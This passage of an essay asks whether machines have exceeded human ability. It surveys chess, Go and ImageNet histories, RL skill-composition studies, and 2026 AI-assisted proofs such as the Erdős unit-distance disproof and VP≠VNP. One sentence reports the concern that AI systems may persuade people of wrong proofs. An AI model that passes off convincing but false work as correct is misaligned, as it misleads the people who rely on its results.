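Experiments with other models support the same conclusion. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) used a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. After reinforcement learning, models could solve puzzles with more numbers than they had trained on, and puzzles whose solutions had a different structure, though some structures remained difficult. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of problems joined together and tested them on chains of three. The smallest model's accuracy was 69 per cent, compared with 40 per cent after ordinary training, and the largest model's was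 78 per cent, compared with 58.

These gains came from new combinations of old skills. Much human discovery also consists of combining known steps in a new order, though a sceptic may not count such combinations as new abilities. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) provides more direct evidence of novelty by identifying 13 internal features associated with reasoning that were inactive early in reinforcement learning and active by the end. That is a small number, and a new internal feature does not necessarily give a model an ability that no person has.

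The narrowing that Yue and colleagues observed may also be avoidable. According to *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026), which used the same kind of number puzzle, reinforcement learning mostly changes how a model begins a solution. The model stops trying some openings but can still finish the solution when given one of them. Changes aimed at the opening recovered up to 38 per cent of the solution coverage without making the first attempt less accurate.

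All these experiments used models far weaker than the leading ones, and none took the most capable people as its starting point. They can show how a system might exceed what it learned from people, but not whether any system has exceeded the most capable people. The mathematical results of 2026 are better evidence on that second question.

Reinforcement learning also needs the test that Ashby required. In mathematics, a computer can check a proof that no person could have found, so training can reward ability above human level. In diplomacy, a person may have to judge which of two proposals is better, and may reject a brilliant one because it looks like a mistake. Training would then push the machine back towards the judge's level.

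## Has a machine already passed the human level?

Machines overtook the best humans at board games years ago. The rules of a game determine who wins, so anyone can check whether progress slowed near the top of the human range. Mathematical proofs offer a similar test. Most other work has no test this clear, so whether a machine has passed the human level in general depends on how much of that work we include.

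### Games and pictures

The human range in chess runs from an Elo rating of about 800, for a beginner, to 2882, which Magnus Carlsen reached in 2014. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), the first complete chess program played at about 800 in 1957, though the sources for such early ratings are poor. In 2006 the program Rybka reached 2902 on a Swedish list of computer ratings, when the highest human rating was 2851. Computers therefore took about 49 years to cross the range. AI Impacts doesn't date the crossing to Deep Blue's victory over Garry Kasparov in 1997, because winning one match doesn't show that a player is stronger overall.

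By July 2020 the best program on the Swedish list had a rating of 3558, which is 676 points above Carlsen's peak. The Elo formula predicts that it would take 98 per cent of the points against him. The list rates programs mainly on games against each other, so the comparison with human ratings is rough, but the lead is too large for that to matter much.

Grace (2020) reports in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* that Go programs were better than human beginners by 1987 at the latest and reached the top of the human range 30 years later. In May 2017, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, in a three-game match. In October, a new version won 89 of 100 games against the May version. Grace reasoned that if the May version would have won more than 11 per cent of a long series against Ke, the new version should win more than half of its games against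 him. Programs spent nearly all of the 30 years in the lower part of the human range. MIRI notes that within a year, Go programs went from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest.

The new version was AlphaGo Zero, which started with random moves and learned only by playing against itself. After three days and about 4.9 million games, it was better than any human player. A person playing ten games a day would need more than 1,300 years to play that many. (The version that won the 89 games was larger and trained for 40 days.) Because AlphaGo Zero learned without human games, nothing in its training marked the point at which it overtook people.

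The third history concerns ImageNet, a large collection of pictures sorted into categories. The player gets five guesses at the category of each picture. In a test for AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), five untrained people had a median error rate of 19 per cent. The benchmark for a trained human was 5.1 per cent, the error rate of the better of two people who had practised on a few hundred pictures. Machines passed the untrained level in 2012 and the trained level in 2015, when they reached an error rate of 4.5 per cent.

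That last victory is uncertain because the machine led by only 0.6 percentage points and the trained person classified only 1,500 pictures. Chance alone could easily have moved the human score by that much. AI Impacts also points out that nobody knows how well a talented person could do after serious training. But by 2021 the best systems were wrong only about 1 per cent of the time, and few people could probably match that.

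| Task | Machines reach the bottom of the human range | Machines pass the top | Time taken | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | About 49 years | 656 Elo points higher by 2020 |
| Go | 1987 or earlier | 2017 | More than 30 years | Still improving in 2020 |
| ImageNet | 2012 (untrained person) | 2015 (trained person) | 3 years | Errors fell from 4.5% to about 1% |

Progress did not stop at the human level on any of these tasks, or even pause there for long. This is good evidence against a general barrier at our level. It is weaker evidence about general ability, because each task has a clear score and a machine can easily attempt it millions of times, while work such as negotiating peace can't be repeated and scored that way.

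A program with a high score in a skill can also have a serious weakness within that skill. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, beat a leading Go program in 14 of 15 games, using a tactic that another program had found by searching for weaknesses. The Go program was far above human level against ordinary play, but it failed to detect that Pelrine was surrounding a large group of its stones.

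### A conjecture about points

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A row of evenly spaced points gives *n* − 1 pairs, and a large square grid gives about 2*n*. We can do better by measuring a different distance on the grid. The number 65 equals both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², so each point well inside a grid of whole numbers has 16 others at a distance of √65. If we shrink the grid until that distance becomes one unit, we get about 8*n* pairs. By choosing better numbers than 65 for larger grids, Erdős reached

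n<sup>1 + C/log log n</sup>

pairs, where C is a constant. As *n* grows, log log *n* slowly grows too, so the exponent sinks back towards 1. Erdős conjectured that this happens with every arrangement.

In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved the conjecture. The model proved that, for infinitely many values of *n*, some arrangement has at least n<sup>1+δ</sup> pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, then showed that δ can be 0.014. At that value, n<sup>1+δ</sup> divided by *n* grows only fivefold each time *n* grows by a factor of 10<sup>50</sup>, but this rate never slows.

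Erdős's grid consists of the numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced this grid with richer number systems, built from equations of higher and higher degree, and projected each system onto the plane. Number theorists had known for decades how to show that suitable systems exist.

In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), a commentary by nine mathematicians, Sawin explained why people might have missed this. The natural way to generalise the grid is to pick one richer number system and take larger and larger pieces of it. But this only gives Erdős's result again, whichever system you pick, so nothing suggests that a series of systems would help. The model instead kept the size of the piece fixed and used larger and larger systems.

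Noga Alon, a leading figure in the field, believes every mathematician working in combinatorial geometry had thought about the problem. Another of the nine, Jacob Tsimerman, had looked for a counterexample. He had considered systems of increasing degree but found them "very scary", because such constructions take a lot of time and often fail.

The people involved in the discovery did little of the mathematics. *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026) credits Lijie Chen with using the model, and Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney with checking the result. The model produced the argument in a single run, and people then improved the writing with another AI tool. The nine outside mathematicians later found a simpler and slightly more general proof. OpenAI had given the model a collection of Erdős's problems, but nobody steered it towards this answer.

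### The Riemann hypothesis and two other results

Prime numbers thin out as numbers get larger, and a standard formula, li(x), estimates how many there are up to x. For one million the formula gives about 78,628, and the true number is 78,498. The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, limits how wrong the estimate can ever be. If π(x) is the true number of primes up to x, the hypothesis implies that

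|π(x) − li(x)| < 0.04 √x ln x

for every x from 2,657 upwards. At one million the limit is about 550, and the actual error is 130.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, thinks this is probably more Lean code than people have ever written. Dozens of people compiled it within a day. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), several independent programs confirmed that the proof is valid, and two tools confirmed that it proves the right statement.

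Alpöge contributed much more here than anyone did to the model's work on Erdős's problem. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) summarises his account. He started with an easier version of the problem, then steered the search towards a setting where he hoped to combine two ideas. Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that the work took months of repeated guidance.

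An earlier attempt shows what Claude could do with less help. The Riemann hypothesis says that all the important points where a certain function equals zero lie on a single line. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes how a staff member challenged Claude to prove this in August. Claude failed, but it raised the share of these points proven to lie on the line from 41.6 per cent to 67.2. The model may have improved between August and November, so we can't tell how much of the later success was due to Alpöge. The proof is therefore strong evidence of what a mathematician and a machine can do together, but weaker evidence of the machine's own ability.

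In two other results the machine did more of the work. The Jacobian conjecture, open since 1939, is about maps that move each point of a space according to polynomial formulas. The conjecture is roughly that if such a map can be reversed near every point, then a single polynomial map reverses it everywhere. *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on Terence Tao's blog What's new, gives a precise statement. In July 2026 Alpöge announced a counterexample in three dimensions, which Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) checked by computer in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. They report that the mathematician Akhil Mathew had prompted the question and that Claude Fable did work that led to the map.

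The other result is about how hard it is to calculate the permanent of a square table of numbers. Each way of choosing one number from every row, without using any column twice, gives a product of the chosen numbers, and the permanent is the sum of all these products. A 20-by-20 table has about 2.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> of them. The determinant is the same sum with some of the signs reversed, and it can be calculated quickly. As Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture* (2026) explains, Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979 that no method using only addition and multiplication is similarly quick for the permanent.

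Anthropic and OpenAI published proofs of Valiant's conjecture about four hours apart in November 2026. *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that an internal version of Claude found Anthropic's proof, wrote the 70-page paper and produced about 73,000 lines of Lean, while the company's researchers helped with the presentation. Tom Gur, a computer scientist at Cambridge, thought the advance went far beyond mathematicians' previous techniques, according to a Chinese newspaper report, *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026).

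### Insight or patience?

A sceptic could accept all of these proofs and still deny that they show a greater mind, because the machines may only work faster, remember more and make more attempts.

Commentary on Erdős's problem offers some support for this. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website about such problems, thinks a good mathematician would have had to do four things to find the solution: spend a lot of time on the problem, seriously try to disprove what Erdős believed, persist with richer number systems, and know enough of the relevant number theory to finish the job. If one good mathematician in ten meets each condition, and the conditions are unrelated, only one in 10,000 meets all four. The model met all of them, and Bloom credits its "superhuman levels of patience" as well as its wide technical knowledge.

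Melanie Matchett Wood believes experts like the nine would have found the counterexample if they had spent as long looking for it as they spent studying the model's proof, but she adds that nobody had a particular reason to assemble such a group. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, said in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming".

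Timothy Gowers, another of the nine, at first misheard the news and thought the model had proved Erdős's conjecture. He spent an evening wondering whether mathematicians would soon be obsolete. He was relieved to learn that the model had disproved it, because he could imagine a machine finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky.

He went on to suggest a way of measuring how much insight a proof requires. Imagine giving an expert a series of hints, coded as briefly as possible, until the expert can work out the rest. If the hints take *k* bits and the remaining work takes time *t*, the difficulty is roughly

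2<sup>k</sup> + t,

because someone without the hints could try all 2<sup>k</sup> possibilities. "Look for a counterexample" might be a single bit, though it would be worth more to an expert who was sure that the conjecture was true. Gowers guessed that the whole series was fairly short for Erdős's problem. He expected a longer one for the proof with which Larry Guth and Nets Katz had solved a closely related problem.

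His formula implies that extra attempts can replace only a little insight. A machine that can explore a million approaches can manage without about 20 bits of hints, but it would have to explore a trillion to manage without 40.

Other experiments show that attempts do help. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a system in which many AI agents work on a problem in rounds and pass on their partial results and failures. The system used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro without internet access, and over 15 rounds it arrived at the central structure of OpenAI's solution to Erdős's problem. The researchers already knew the conjecture was false when they chose it, which removed one of Bloom's obstacles, at least for them.

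OpenAI put far more effort into the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. In September 2026 its model proved that solutions can break down in finite time. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents worked on the problem, at a cost of millions of dollars, and that the effort began a week before the announcement. If all of them had worked the whole week, they would have done about 190 years of continuous work.

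The number of attempts is unlikely to be the full explanation, though. Tao judged that brute force would have been very unlikely to find the Jacobian counterexample. Claude was already much faster than any mathematician in August, when it failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Arul Shankar, who studied a record of the model's reasoning on Erdős's problem, saw it move quickly through many ideas, then work methodically once it reached the crucial one. Choosing which idea to pursue is a large part of what we call insight in people. Shankar concluded that current models can have "original ingenious ideas".

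The distinction matters less to the argument than the sceptic supposes. Chalmers does not count extra speed alone, but a slowed-down model would still know more mathematics than any person. Patience is a real advantage too. If Ada could pursue an unpromising approach for a year without getting discouraged, she would prove theorems she now misses, and we would call her a better mathematician.

The source of a machine's lead matters more to anyone who expects a much greater mind to follow. If the lead came only from making more attempts, then a thousand times as many attempts would replace only about ten more bits of hints. The machine would be above us, but each further step would take far more attempts than the last. Gowers saw no obvious sign that the model searched less efficiently than people do, and he bet that progress was not about to level off.

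### Where machines still fall short

MIRI expects weak AI systems to have a "strange mix of subhuman and superhuman skills", which fairly describes the systems of 2026. OpenAI reported in November that in the previous month its agents completed, without help, an estimated 46 per cent of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. The company's staff do such tasks as ordinary work. The agents may not have used the model that produced the company's best proofs, but it is still striking that they failed at about half of the two-to-four-hour tasks a month after OpenAI announced the Navier–Stokes result.

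The agents are improving quickly. The figure has risen from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent, and it may not stay there for long. But forecasting that machines will soon do these tasks is different from observing that they can do them now.

AI's performance in mathematics is uneven as well. An elliptic curve is a kind of equation, and its rank measures how rich its supply of fractional solutions is. Quanta Magazine reported in November that AI-assisted searches had raised the record rank from at least 29 to at least 32 since August. The main idea behind the searches, however, was a technique that the mathematician Noam Elkies had pioneered in 2006.

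A list of solved problems also leaves out the failures. Wood warns that the disproof of Erdős's conjecture doesn't show how often AI systems have produced convincing proofs that were wrong. She thinks it will often be easier for a machine to persuade people that it has a proof than to find a correct one. Lean removes this danger for results that someone has translated into it, but there is no equivalent way to check a business plan or a medical diagnosis.

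### Four standards

Whether a machine has passed the human level depends on what it has to be better at. The table compares individual machines, or systems that people run as a single machine, with the best human at each thing.

| The machine must be better than any human at | Has one passed? | Is it still true that nobody has observed a greater mind? |
|---|---|---|
| One task | Yes, long ago | No |
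| One field | Probably, if the field is solving stated mathematical problems | Probably not |
| Most fields | The evidence doesn't show it | Yes, as far as anyone can tell |
| Every field | No | Yes |

The first standard is too easy to be interesting. A pocket calculator meets it, and no critic of the argument doubted that machines could beat people at arithmetic. Chess and Go programs are more impressive, but they can only play games.

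The results of 2026 matter for the second standard. No mathematician has ever settled as many famous problems in one year as these systems did. Torres notes that OpenAI also released 377 results in October, most of them from a single prompt. People deserve some of the credit, especially for the Riemann hypothesis, and the results came from several models rather than one. Even so, the internal version of Claude proved Valiant's conjecture, which every specialist had failed to do for 47 years, and the OpenAI model settled a problem that specialists had failed to solve for nearly 80 years.

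A human champion can also solve a problem that everyone else has missed without being the best at every other problem. The case for the machines is stronger because the problems they solved come from geometry, algebra, number theory and the theory of computation, and few people could even follow the proofs in all four fields.

The case is weaker for mathematics as a whole. Mathematicians also build theories, choose definitions and decide which questions are worth asking. Gowers guesses that AI will soon reach a high level at these too, which implies that in May 2026 he thought it had not yet. The nine mathematicians simplified the disproof within weeks, and Sawin found an explicit exponent that the model had not supplied.

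Nobody has made the comparison the third standard requires, which is with the best people in every field, such as the best surgeon, the best negotiator and the best novelist. Success in mathematics is only weak evidence of success in these other fields. Even in software, where machines get a lot of practice and fairly clear feedback, OpenAI's own figures count against the claim. The systems could already be ahead in more fields than we know, because we have trouble recognising judgement better than our own.

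The fourth standard, being better than every human in every field, is the easiest to decide because a single failure rules a system out. An agent that can't write most of the model-serving code that OpenAI's engineers write doesn't meet it. A collection of the best systems would also fail, unless one of them could do what the others can't.

The premise that nobody has observed a mind greater than a human's was never true of single tasks, and it is probably no longer true of solving mathematical problems. Anyone who doubts that a machine could outthink the best people in any serious intellectual field can now examine examples instead of relying on arguments about what is possible. But there is still no example of a mind that is better than every human at nearly everything.
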